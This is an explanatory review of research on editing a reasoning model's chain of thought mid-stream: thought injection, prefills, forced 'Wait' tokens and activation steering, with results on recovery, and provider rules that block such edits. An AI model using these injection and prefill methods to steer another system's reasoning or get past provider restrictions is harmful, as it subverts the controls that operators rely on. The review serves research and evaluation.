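# Does editing a model's reasoning mid-stream damage its coherence on later steps?

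## How step-by-step reasoning is generated and where an edit enters

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long working, called the chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Because that working is ordinary text, someone else can change it while the model is still producing it. Researchers replace a sentence to see what happens, and developers cut the working short to save money. Anyone with access to the network's internals can also alter the numbers it uses to compute the next word. These are all mid-stream edits, meaning outside changes to a model's reasoning text or internal state made before the model has finished answering.

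### One token at a time

Models read and write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling program draws one of them, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the probability of a continuation is a product of single steps:

p(xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₖ) = p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

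The formula doesn't record where a token came from. If an editor replaces one token, the probability of every later token is conditioned on the replacement, and the model continues from it using the same computation as for a token it generated itself. Chat formats mark whose turn it is, but inserted reasoning sits inside the model's own turn. According to OpenAI's API reference, any message labelled as the assistant's is presumed to be something the model wrote earlier.

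The model generates its chain of thought the same way it generates any other text. In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) describes it as plain text between marker tokens, which the surrounding software detects so that it can route the text into a separate stream.

A model treats inserted text as its own earlier writing by default, but it can detect when the text differs from its usual style or argues for something it would rarely write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some recent models detect these cues part of the time.

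### What later tokens read

Almost all current models are transformers, and two parts of that design matter here. The first is the residual stream, a vector that the model holds at each token position, typically several thousand numbers long. The vector begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

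The second part is attention, which moves information from one position to another. At every layer, the model computes two more vectors from each position's residual stream, a key and a value. For a later token, the model computes a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and adds a mixture of the earlier values to that token's position, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The software stores the keys and values because later tokens need them repeatedly. Information only flows forward, so a later token never changes the ones before it.

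A text edit therefore leaves the stored keys and values before it intact and makes those from the edit onward out of date. The same rule affects billing for Anthropic's Claude models. According to *Thinking*, the company's guide to reasoning in these models, dropping a block of reasoning changes the cached text from that block's position onward.

An edit to the internals works differently. Suppose an editor adds a vector to the residual stream at some layer for ten tokens and then stops. The vector may change which tokens are sampled. It also changes the keys and values that higher layers compute at those ten positions, and later tokens continue to attend to them. If the editor then clears the stored keys and values and reruns the model on the transcript without the vector, only any change in wording remains.

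### Three points of entry, on one problem

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, illustrate their edits on a small word problem. Writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. What is the original? A short correct chain runs:

1. Call the number N. The new number is 500 + N.
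2. So 500 + N = 9N − 12.
3. So 8N = 512.
4. So N = 64. (Check: 564 = 576 − 12.)

The first way to edit the reasoning is to change its text. An editor might change line 3 to "8N = 488", a sign error, and let the model continue from there. Dividing by 8 now gives 61. Inserting text into the reasoning as if the model had written it is called thought injection.

Von Recum and colleagues used seven text edits, at points 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the way through a chain. They deleted everything after the edit and had the same model resume. Two edits were meant to be harmless: a different model wrote one correct step or rephrased the chain so far. Two added noise, either random characters making up a third of the current step or a paragraph from Wikipedia (in the printed sample, one on the federal government's power to end slavery). The other three were hostile: the opening of a chain on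 an unrelated topic, a wrong reasoning step, and a false mathematical fact. The sample false fact was that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. In the problem, nine times the number is 12 more, so a model that accepted both statements would have no solution.

Another language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, was prompted to write the wrong steps, but the printed sample is correct. It restates line 2 above, that the new number is 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original. One sample is weak evidence, but if many of the "wrong" steps were right, recovery from that edit would look easier than it is.

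Text edits are usually made with a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn and that the model must continue. In a simple example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun is followed by an answer that already begins "The best answer is (", so the next token will almost certainly be a letter. Wang and colleagues put prefills in three places: the reasoning, the first 25 or so words of the answer, and an entire earlier turn of the conversation that never took place.

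The smallest text edit is a forced token, a single word or marker that the editor inserts at a chosen point. If the editor inserts "Wait" after line 4, the model has to continue from that word, most likely with some kind of check. If the editor inserts the end-of-thinking marker after line 2, the model has to answer after writing the equation but before doing the division. In the extreme case, which Ronacher describes, DwarfStar (a program for running DeepSeek's models) turns reasoning off by supplying the marker before the model has written anything.

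The last kind of edit changes the model's activations and leaves the existing text alone. While the model is processing "8N =", the editor adds a vector to the residual stream, scaled to a chosen strength. The vector might represent the sea, or uncertainty. Adding a vector that represents a concept is called concept injection. When the purpose is to change how the model behaves, often over many tokens, the usual name is activation steering. After the edit, the model may still write 512 as the next token, or it may start to doubt its equation or mention seawater in the algebra.

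Thought injection, which is easy to confuse with concept injection, leaves a sentence in the transcript that a reader can point to and the model can reread and reject. Concept injection leaves no such sentence, so the model can respond only to the vector's effects on its stored keys and values and on whatever it has written since. A result about one kind of injection may therefore not apply to the other.

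### Why people edit reasoning, and who still can

Much of the editing is done for research. If changing a step changes the answer, the step probably helped produce it. Safety evaluators prefill misbehaviour to see whether a model continues it. Wang and colleagues note that editing or resampling a model's output is a building block of AI control, the study of how to use a model safely when its operators do not trust it. Other edits are meant to save computation. A contribution to llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own machine, gives the example of stopping a model's thinking after a time limit, appending the end-of-thinking marker, and letting it answer (matteoserva, 2025). Editing can also correct behaviour. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, recommended prefilling to skip preambles, enforce a format or keep a role-played character consistent, though even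 then the technique did not work with extended thinking switched on.

All of these edits are possible with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers can reach a hosted model only through the provider's interface, which gives no access to activations, and by late 2026 most of the large providers had also closed off much of the text.

DeepSeek is the exception. Its *Chat Completions API* has a beta feature that accepts both the start of the answer and text for the chain of thought, so callers can use thought injection through a hosted service.

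Anthropic restricts edits to reasoning the most. Claude 4.6 and later models reject any request that ends in a prefilled answer, and earlier ones reject it while thinking is on. Developers receive a summary of the reasoning or an empty field, never the raw text, along with an encrypted copy to pass back. Within the latest turn, they may not edit, reorder or partly drop the reasoning blocks. On the newest models, the rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* also cover what comes before a block. Changing the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message produces an error, unless the developer opts to have the affected reasoning removed. This check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on several other models. The stated reason is to prevent distillation, which is training a rival model on Claude's outputs. A user could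 otherwise get Claude to print the reasoning inside an encrypted block by rewriting the conversation before it.

OpenAI likewise withholds raw reasoning tokens. A version of its *Reasoning models* guide written for GPT-5.5 advises developers to return reasoning items unchanged, and to return them encrypted if OpenAI does not store the conversation. The evidence on prefilling is informal. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a user reports that the API will not continue a partial answer. On some newer models, developers cannot make even the crude edit of skipping the reasoning altogether. OpenAI's current guide lists GPT-6 Astra as rejecting it.

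Google's rules are looser in one respect, because they let developers insert actions the model never took, without letting them edit its hidden reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, requires developers to return encrypted signatures during function calling, when the model asks outside software to do something. With Gemini 3, a missing signature causes an error during function calling but not in ordinary text, though quality may suffer. Google publishes dummy signatures for developers who must bring in function calls from another model, but strongly discourages the practice.

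Because of these rules, most experiments on edited reasoning use open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and their results may not hold for the strongest current systems, which outsiders cannot edit in the same way. When a closed model's thinking could not be edited, Wang and colleagues switched off the real reasoning and opened an imitation thinking block in the visible answer. This workaround is reasonable, but it does not test the model's native chain of thought. Such work will also become harder to repeat, because Claude Opus 4.5, the model they examined most closely, is due for retirement on January 22, 2027.

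### Five kinds of damage

"Damage" can mean several things, and an edit may cause one kind without the others. The table gives a continuation showing each kind, again using the altered line "8N = 488".

| Damage | Meaning | Example after "8N = 488" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The final answer is false | "So N = 61." |
| Self-contradiction | Later text conflicts with earlier steps, or a conclusion does not follow from the premises just stated (non-entailment) | "So N = 64." |
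| Invented premise | A false statement in the reasoning supports the answer the edit pushed toward | "The new number is 12 more than nine times the original." |
| Fabricated explanation | A reason given afterwards leaves out the edit and names another cause | "I misread 'less' as 'more'." |
| Extra length | The model needs more text to reach its answer | Several rounds of rechecking, then "N = 64." |

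The invented premise in the table would make the altered line true, since 500 + N = 9N + 12 gives 8N = 488. The fabricated explanation, "I misread the problem", has no support in the transcript. A model that instead blamed a sign error in line 3 would be reporting what it could see, because the bad line looks like its own work in the transcript, even though an editor put the error there. Neither the invented premise nor the fabricated explanation shows an intention to deceive.

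Reasoning is coherent when later text agrees with the problem, with earlier steps and with the model's own conclusion. A changed answer is the easiest effect of an edit to count, but it is a poor measure of coherence. In one of Wang and colleagues' test questions, a model has to choose between indie games and blockbuster games. Suppose a model that normally picks indie games picks blockbusters after reasoning in favour of them is inserted. The edit changed the answer, but the output is coherent because the conclusion follows from the reasoning above it. If the model had picked indie games without revising the inserted reasoning, it would have kept its usual answer but contradicted its stated reasons.

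Arithmetic complicates this because the model can still check its work against the original problem. A model that goes from "8N = 488" to 61 divides correctly, but it misses an error that line 2 would have exposed, and its answer does not fit the problem. A model that writes "So N = 64" directly under the same line gives the correct answer, but its working does not support it.

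## Inserted and rewritten reasoning: when models recover

Two groups measured how often models get back to the right answer after someone edits their reasoning, with nearly opposite results. Von Recum and colleagues, whose seven text edits the previous section described, found that models almost always recover. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that inserted text could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92 percent. Both groups used open-weight models from 2025, and five models appear in both studies, so most of the difference must come from the edits and problems they used.

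### Edits in the middle of a chain

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Five are distillations of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large reasoning model. The other four come from Nvidia, Microsoft, LG and Alibaba. The test used 600 problems from mathematics competitions, 231 in science and 326 in logic. All nine models had already solved every problem, so a wrong answer after an edit could not simply mean that the problem was too hard. The researchers made seven edits at each of five positions in every chain of reasoning, which gave 35 altered versions per chain. The model that wrote the chain then continued each version eight times, for a total of about 2.9 million continuations.

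Their main measure is majority robustness. A model counts as robust on an altered chain if at least ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 of its N continuations reach the correct answer, which means at least five of eight. This keeps one or two unlucky samples from counting as damage, but a model can get a perfect score even if three of its eight continuations fail on every problem.

By this measure, most models scored nearly perfectly on most edits. The table gives mean robustness scores, in percent, for mathematics problems edited a tenth of the way through the chain, where edits generally did the most harm.

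| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Wikipedia paragraph | Unrelated thought | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 81.6 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 86.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 77.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 84.0 | 80.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
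| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 83.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.9 | 93.8 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 93.2 | 48.7 | 99.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 84.7 | 96.6 | 99.1 |

The researchers report no run in which a model resumed an untouched chain, so the closest control is the run with a correct step written by another model. Compared with that control, a wrong step lowered scores by at most 3.5 percentage points, and only the smallest model lost that much. Some of the "wrong" steps may have been correct, as the printed sample was. But the printed false fact is false, and models recovered equally well from false facts, scoring from 82.9 percent (the 1.5B model) to 99.6 percent (QwQ-32B) at the same position.

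Later edits usually did less harm. The 1.5B model's score rose to 93.3 percent when the wrong step came nine tenths of the way through. This is unsurprising, since by then the chain contains most of the correct working. QwQ-32B was an exception, and its score after an inserted Wikipedia paragraph fell from 84.7 percent for the earliest insertion to 76.5 percent for the latest. Unrelated thoughts also hurt it more when they came late. A single sentence opening an unrelated train of thought cut EXAONE-Deep-32B's score to 48.7 percent, although the other edits had little effect on it. Von Recum and colleagues call the models "generally robust", which is fair as an average but could badly mislead a developer using one particular model.

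Two further tests measured how much recovery depends on the model that continues the reasoning. In the first, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps into logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B answered 99.1 percent of the problems correctly after five wrong steps, compared with 99.8 percent after one. The 7B distillation's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 84.9 percent, and the 1.5B model's fell from 63.4 to 45.6 percent.

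In the second test, one model began the chain and another took over after the edit. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1 percent of the time from chains that the 1.5B model had started, compared with 99.3 percent from its own. The 1.5B model recovered 67.1 percent of the time from QwQ-32B's chains, compared with 65.3 percent from its own. The quality of the earlier reasoning therefore had little effect on how often either model recovered.

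### Doubt after an edit

Von Recum and colleagues read the continuations and found that models often expressed doubt immediately after the edit. On the problem about the two-digit number, the 14B distillation responded to the Wikipedia paragraph with "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and went back to the algebra. It rejected the false fact by restating the condition in the problem. Even after the correct step, it wrote "Wait", checked that putting a 5 in front of 23 makes 523, and moved on. It took longer to recover from the unrelated thought, starting an example about facial recognition before noting that it had gone off track.

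The researchers counted such reactions by having a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit indicated a problem in the earlier reasoning. In unedited chains, 15.3 percent of sentences did. The rate jumped after an edit, with the smallest jump after harmless edits, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Larger models showed the jump more consistently.

The researchers conclude that doubt is a central means of recovery. This is plausible because a model that writes "that's a different topic" has put a reason to change course into the text, where it can influence every later token. But the direct evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Doubt was only slightly more common in chains that went on to the correct answer. The label also covers remarks that earlier text is irrelevant, so any model that comments on a stray Wikipedia paragraph counts as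 doubting, whatever it does next. Although the labels agreed well with those of four human annotators, half of the sentences in that check were machine-written variations on typical doubtful phrases, which are easier to classify than real reasoning. The researchers also ran a better test, in which they added doubt by appending "Wait" and measured whether recovery improved. The gains were mostly small and are discussed in the section on forced tokens.

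Recovery also takes extra text. In models other than Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a wrong step lengthened chains by 9 to 32 percent and a false fact by 11 to 66 percent. A change of subject evidently takes much more text to recover from than a plain error. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened chains by 53 percent for EXAONE-Deep-32B, 167 percent for QwQ-32B and 665 percent for the 1.5B model, not counting the inserted text.

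Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus needs separate treatment because its chains grew by more than 300 percent under every edit, including 404 percent after a single correct step. A model is unlikely to need that much extra text to absorb a correct step, and no other model's chains grew by even 14 percent in that condition. The increase is more likely an artefact, perhaps of how the original lengths were recorded or how the model was restarted. Including Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus in the averages over all nine models raises the average overhead from 6 to 50 percent for a correct step and from 16 to 58 percent for a wrong one.

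### The paraphrase

In mathematics, the most damaging edit was a paraphrase that was meant to be harmless. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, reworded everything up to the chosen point and was instructed to keep every detail and the order of the steps. The 14B distillation then scored 81.3 percent, compared with 98.8 percent after a wrong step at the same position. All five DeepSeek distillations and the Nvidia model did worse after an early paraphrase than after an early error.

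Bad paraphrasing explains only part of this loss in accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare 100 mathematical paraphrases with the originals, and it rated 93 as equivalent. Even if every faulty paraphrase led to a wrong answer, accuracy would fall by about 7 points, but the 14B model lost more than twice that. The amount of replaced text doesn't explain the loss either, because a paraphrase late in the chain replaces nearly all the reasoning and did the least harm.

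The researchers' explanation is that paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt. In the paper's printed sample, the original contains "Hmm", "maybe there's a simpler way" and "Let me see", which the paraphrase replaces with smooth exposition. Only 6.8 percent of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, less than half the usual rate. Because confident text makes more confident text likely, the models continued in the same style, expressing doubt in 7.6 percent of the sentences they wrote next. With fewer checks, they finished sooner and made more mistakes.

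The changes in length fit this account for only some models. Von Recum and colleagues report that chains became about 60 percent shorter in most models, but their figures by model show this for only three of the nine, all DeepSeek distillations with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Chains shortened by 22 to 44 percent in four others and grew to more than three times their original length in the remaining two. QwQ-32B's chains shortened by 44 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, so shorter reasoning is not always worse. The Nvidia model lost accuracy even though it wrote far more than before, so it is very unlikely to have failed by stopping too soon.

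Missing hedges may be only part of the explanation. The paraphrases read like the tidy solutions of an ordinary chat model, and they may move a distilled model toward that whole way of answering, including its low level of doubt. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the residual stream to tell edited chains from unedited ones. These reached 99.6 percent accuracy for paraphrases, much higher than for most other edits. The models therefore represent reworded reasoning differently, though this does not establish that the difference causes the errors. Removing only the expressions of doubt, and leaving the rest of the wording alone, would help to separate the two explanations.

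### Unhelpful text at the start

Yang and colleagues put the inserted text at the very beginning of the reasoning, before the model had written anything. They drew 2,064 questions from five test sets in mathematics, science and programming, and prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought. One of their questions asks for the value of a fifth-degree polynomial at 8. The four kinds, with an example of each, are:

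- **Uninformative:** rambling that never mentions the polynomial.
- **Irrelevant:** an answer to some other question, for instance one about photosynthesis.
- **Misdirecting:** a solution to a slightly different problem, here a third-degree polynomial at 6.
- **Incorrect:** an attempt at the right problem that arrives at 1/9, where the answer is 3/56.

They first showed these thoughts to DeepSeek distillations with 7 to 70 billion parameters and asked a yes-or-no question for each kind, such as whether the thought had solved the given question rather than a different one. The large models were nearly perfect at identifying irrelevant thoughts. All the models were poor at recognising incorrect ones, which is harder because it requires checking the solution.

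Then the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' reasoning and let them continue. Without an insertion, every model answered more than 70 percent of the questions correctly. Every kind of inserted thought lowered accuracy, and the irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting ones lowered it most. In the worst case, a model lost 92 percent of its original accuracy, a loss that would take a model from 75 percent correct to 6 percent. The models' ability to recognise an irrelevant thought when asked evidently did not carry over to recovering from one.

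Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the inserted irrelevant thought was short. When only the first tenth was inserted, the smallest distillation scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed the same tendency. The gap shrank as the inserted text grew longer, and all sizes did about equally badly with complete irrelevant thoughts. This conflicts with von Recum and colleagues' finding that larger models recover better.

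Yang and colleagues read 60 of the 70B model's chains. In 28 of 30 failures the model carried on with the irrelevant topic, even though 29 of those 30 chains contained at least one moment of self-checking. The model checked its work without checking that it was solving the right problem. This limits how much of the recovery doubt can explain. A "Wait" helps if the next few sentences return to the question, which often doesn't happen. Telling the models in advance that their earlier thoughts might contain mistakes barely changed accuracy, with effects between −5 and +2 percentage points.

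Among the 30 successes, the model detected the mismatch while reasoning in 16 cases and reached the right answer by luck in 5. In the other 9, its reasoning never recovered, and it solved the problem afresh in the final answer. A score based on final answers counts these 9 as ordinary recoveries. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that could distinguish the two. It inserts an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the reasoning, then checks the rest of the reasoning and the final answer separately.

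A model can also recover from a mistake without identifying it, by working from the problem again. Von Recum and colleagues separately tested whether their models could find the first mistake in someone else's chain. The 7B distillation found it in only 17.5 percent of logical-deduction chains, but on logic problems it reached the right answer 94.2 percent of the time after a wrong step in its own reasoning.

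### Why the two studies disagree

The most useful evidence on the disagreement comes from a third experiment, which varied several of the suspected causes. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted the reasoning of 15 open-weight models by inserting "Wait. Let me think" and then the first fifth of the same model's reasoning on a different question. They inserted this text at the start of the original chain or after 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of it. One test set consisted of 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models answered correctly eight times out of eight.

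On these easy questions, the models recovered 74.9 percent of the time on average. They recovered more often when the distraction came later: the average was 56 percent when it came first, 77 percent when it came after a fifth of the model's own reasoning, and 81 percent when it came after four fifths. The table gives recovery rates in percent for six of the models. The last column is from a rerun that kept the model's own first paragraph, usually a restatement of the question, before the distraction.

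| Model | Distraction first | After 20% | After 60% | First paragraph kept, then distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 44.0 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 89.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 48.5 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 91.5 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 21.0 | 70.5 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 53.0 | 79.5 | 88.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 16.5 | 29.0 | 41.0 | 55.0 |

The first three rows largely reconcile the two findings about size. They are DeepSeek distillations that von Recum and colleagues also tested, and Yang and colleagues used the two larger ones. The 32B model is the worst of the three when the distraction comes first and the best when it comes after 60 percent of the chain. A larger model may be better both at following the line of thought its text begins with and at returning to one it has already established.

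Average recovery from a distraction at the start of the reasoning rose from 56 to about 85 percent when only the model's own first paragraph was kept. That paragraph restates the question, which is still in the prompt, so it adds no information. Li and Goyal suggest that the restatement anchors the reasoning that follows. They may be right, but they did not test a first paragraph that said something else, so any opening in the model's own words might work as well.

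Keeping the paragraph brought average recovery across all five positions to 83.5 percent or more in 12 of the 15 models. Li and Goyal name two exceptions, LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which stayed below 60 percent. QwQ-32B is a third, at 79.0 percent in their own figures. The results for later positions are hard to interpret. A chain that is already 20 or 80 percent complete should contain its first paragraph anyway, yet R1-Qwen-1.5B gained 28 points at the 20 percent mark and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 29.5 points at the 80 percent mark. Something else must have changed in the rerun, so the comparison at the very start is more reliable.

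The position of the edit therefore explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Von Recum and colleagues made all their edits at least 10 percent of the way through the reasoning, by which point a model has normally restated the problem. Yang and colleagues inserted text at the very start, so their models had no reasoning of their own to return to.

The harm at the start of a chain seems to come from text about the wrong problem, not from unfamiliar wording. Li and Goyal also opened chains with correct partial reasoning from stronger models, and all 15 models still got at least 98 percent right on questions they could already solve every time. Distractions taken from other models did about as much harm as distractions taken from the model itself.

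Models also tend to recover less often when the inserted text is longer. The unrelated thought in the study by von Recum and colleagues was one sentence, and the 32B distillation scored 94.1 percent after it. The same model recovered 70.5 percent of the time from Li and Goyal's much longer distraction, even though that distraction came later in the chain. The problems differ, so this comparison is rough. Within their own experiment, Li and Goyal doubled the length of a distraction placed at the start, and recovery fell in 12 of the 15 models, by 12 points or more in three of them. Yang and colleagues went further by inserting complete thoughts that end in a final answer, after which a model would most naturally write the end-of-thinking marker.

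Problem selection has a smaller but real effect. When Li and Goyal chose questions separately for each model, including ones it solved only some of the time, average recovery fell from about 75 to 54 percent. QwQ-32B recovered on 69.4 percent of the questions it always solved and on 35.0 percent of those it solved one time in eight. Much of this drop is expected, because a model that usually fails a question will usually fail it after an edit too. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, which raised their scores. Selection cannot explain a 92 percent loss, though, because that loss is measured against the model's own unedited performance. It also cannot explain why R1-Qwen-32B recovered only 21 percent of the time on questions it otherwise never missed.

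Training also affects recovery, in a way that ordinary test scores do not reveal. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics average of the 15 models but the second-worst recovery rate, 33.4 percent. Qwen3-1.7B, whose average was more than 20 points lower, recovered 98.4 percent of the time. To test whether a teacher model can pass on this weakness, Li and Goyal trained small models on only correct solutions from three teachers. The students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, although they did about as well on ordinary problems. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems itself and is rewarded for correct answers, then raised their recovery rates by 15 to 29 points and closed the gap. This is probably because a model learning from its own attempts has to deal with its own false starts, while a model copying correct solutions encounters far fewer of them.

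### One wrong digit after correct working

The edits so far put something questionable at the start or in the middle of the reasoning. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, left every step correct and changed only the result. DeepSeek-R1 had multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 and got 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit to get 159,973,389,714,262, then gave the model the question and the edited reasoning. The model redid the calculation with correct partial sums up to the last addition, then wrote the altered number as the total. This is a clear case of non-entailment, because the last two numbers do not add up to that total.

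The researchers pasted the altered text into the user's message under the words "Below is your previous thought", and the model then reasoned afresh, so this was not an edit to reasoning in progress. Placing the text in the user's message should have made the error easier to catch. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), when "The answer is 3" appears in the model's own turn after a question about 1 + 1, the model ends its turn without comment, but it corrects the same sentence when it comes from the user. Perhaps the label "your previous thought" cancelled that advantage.

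When a single digit was altered, Cui and colleagues scored a model 1 if it adopted the altered digit and 0.5 if it kept the correct one. On word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1.00, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. There were only six such problems, and DeepSeek-R1 stopped without giving any answer on some of them, so its timings cover just three. The results establish that the failure happens, but six problems are too small a sample to estimate reliably how often.

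Telling the models that the earlier thought was wrong and that they should ignore it had mixed effects. Kimi k1.5 and Doubao still adopted the false digit every time, while DeepSeek-R1's rate of adopting it fell slightly to 0.83 and o3-mini's rose from 0.50 to 0.75. Starting DeepSeek-R1's answer with a sentence that rejected the earlier thinking lowered its rate to 0.50 on the word problems but did not help with multiplication.

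Whether a model recovered seems to have depended on how much it recalculated. On the three word problems with timings, DeepSeek-R1 originally took between 74 and 150 seconds. Given the altered reasoning, it took 14 to 18 seconds and adopted the false digit. The more resistant o3-mini took longer than it had the first time. A wrong digit at the end of correct working gives a model little reason for doubt, and the checking passages in the old reasoning may even have made the result look verified. When Cui and colleagues deleted the self-reflection from the altered text in their addition problems, the average score improved from 0.875 to 0.5, which means full resistance, though this result also comes from very few cases.

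Models were generally more likely to resist a change when the researchers altered more digits. The researchers suspect that resistance depends on the size of the numerical discrepancy. In one word problem, a model calculated a total of $1,151,679,562, noted that the supplied figure was $3,000 lower, and kept its own total.

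## Forced tokens: making a model think longer or stop early

If a model misses an error because it recalculates too little, an obvious remedy is to make it keep going. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a simple way to do this in *s1*, called budget forcing. To lengthen the reasoning, the sampling program replaces the model's end-of-thinking marker with "Wait" and lets the model continue. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the marker itself once the chain reaches a limit, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:".

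In their example, the question is how many r's there are in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter, skipped one of the two adjacent r's, and was about to stop at 2. After a forced "Wait", it spelled the word again and counted 3.

They made their model, s1-32B, by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Budget forcing raised its score on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, from 15 of 30 problems to 17, or from 50 to 57 percent. The gain levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and blocking the marker too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop. The table gives accuracy in percent when the researchers blocked the marker twice and appended different words. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 doctoral-level science questions.

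| Forced continuation | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Marker blocked, nothing added | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Blocking the marker without adding a word lowered accuracy on two of the three tests, so extra length alone did not help. The evidence for "Wait" in particular is weak, because it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem.

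### Right answers that turn wrong

Later tests found less benefit. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined s1-32B's published outputs and found that some answers oscillated between right and wrong. With one "Wait", the model solved one problem and missed another, and with two, those results were reversed.

Wu illustrates the pattern with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model first chooses 9.11, switches to 9.8 after one "Wait", and returns to 9.11 after another. In its last argument, the model correctly notes that 0.11 is less than 0.8 but then claims that 9.11 has the larger whole-number part, so the second "Wait" made its reasoning incoherent as well as its answer wrong.

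Usually, though, adding "Wait" didn't change the answer. In Wu's repeated runs on AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept its answer 98.9 percent of the time after the first "Wait", and its accuracy stayed at 77.8 percent. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7 percent of the time.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three small DeepSeek distillations and found that accuracy rose at first and then fell. In one case it went from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then dropped to 70.3 percent at 15,980 tokens. They argue that even the early gain is an illusion, produced by answers becoming more varied. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line with mean m and variance v, and the reward is a bell curve with centre c and variance w. The expected reward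 is then

E[reward] = 1/√(2π(v + w)) × exp(−(m − c)² / (2(v + w)))

This is largest when v + w = (m − c)², so more variation helps up to that point and then hurts. If the average answer is already close to the correct one, more variation only hurts.

Ghosal and colleagues also sampled several answers after each "Wait" and found that the answers became more varied, with variation rising steeply where accuracy fell. This supports their explanation of the decline, but their explanation of the early gain is less convincing. A nearly right mathematics answer scores nothing, so random variation would rarely turn a wrong answer into the correct one. When most answers are already right, it should introduce more errors than it corrects.

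Models that already check their own work seem to gain least from being forced to think longer. *The Markovian Thinker* reports that budget forcing almost always lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek distillations and suggests the extra tokens ["often overwrite useful partial work"].

The experiment in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) allowed up to 20 forced continuations per round.

Muennighoff and colleagues had left open whether a model trained with reinforcement learning would benefit more. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested this on Qwen3.5-4B after training it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt. They removed its end-of-thinking marker and final answer, appended "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. The model wrote roughly 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens. Its accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 percentage points on GPQA and 5.0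 on a programming test. The gains may be small because the model was trained under a tight limit, so the result may not hold for models trained with a higher one.

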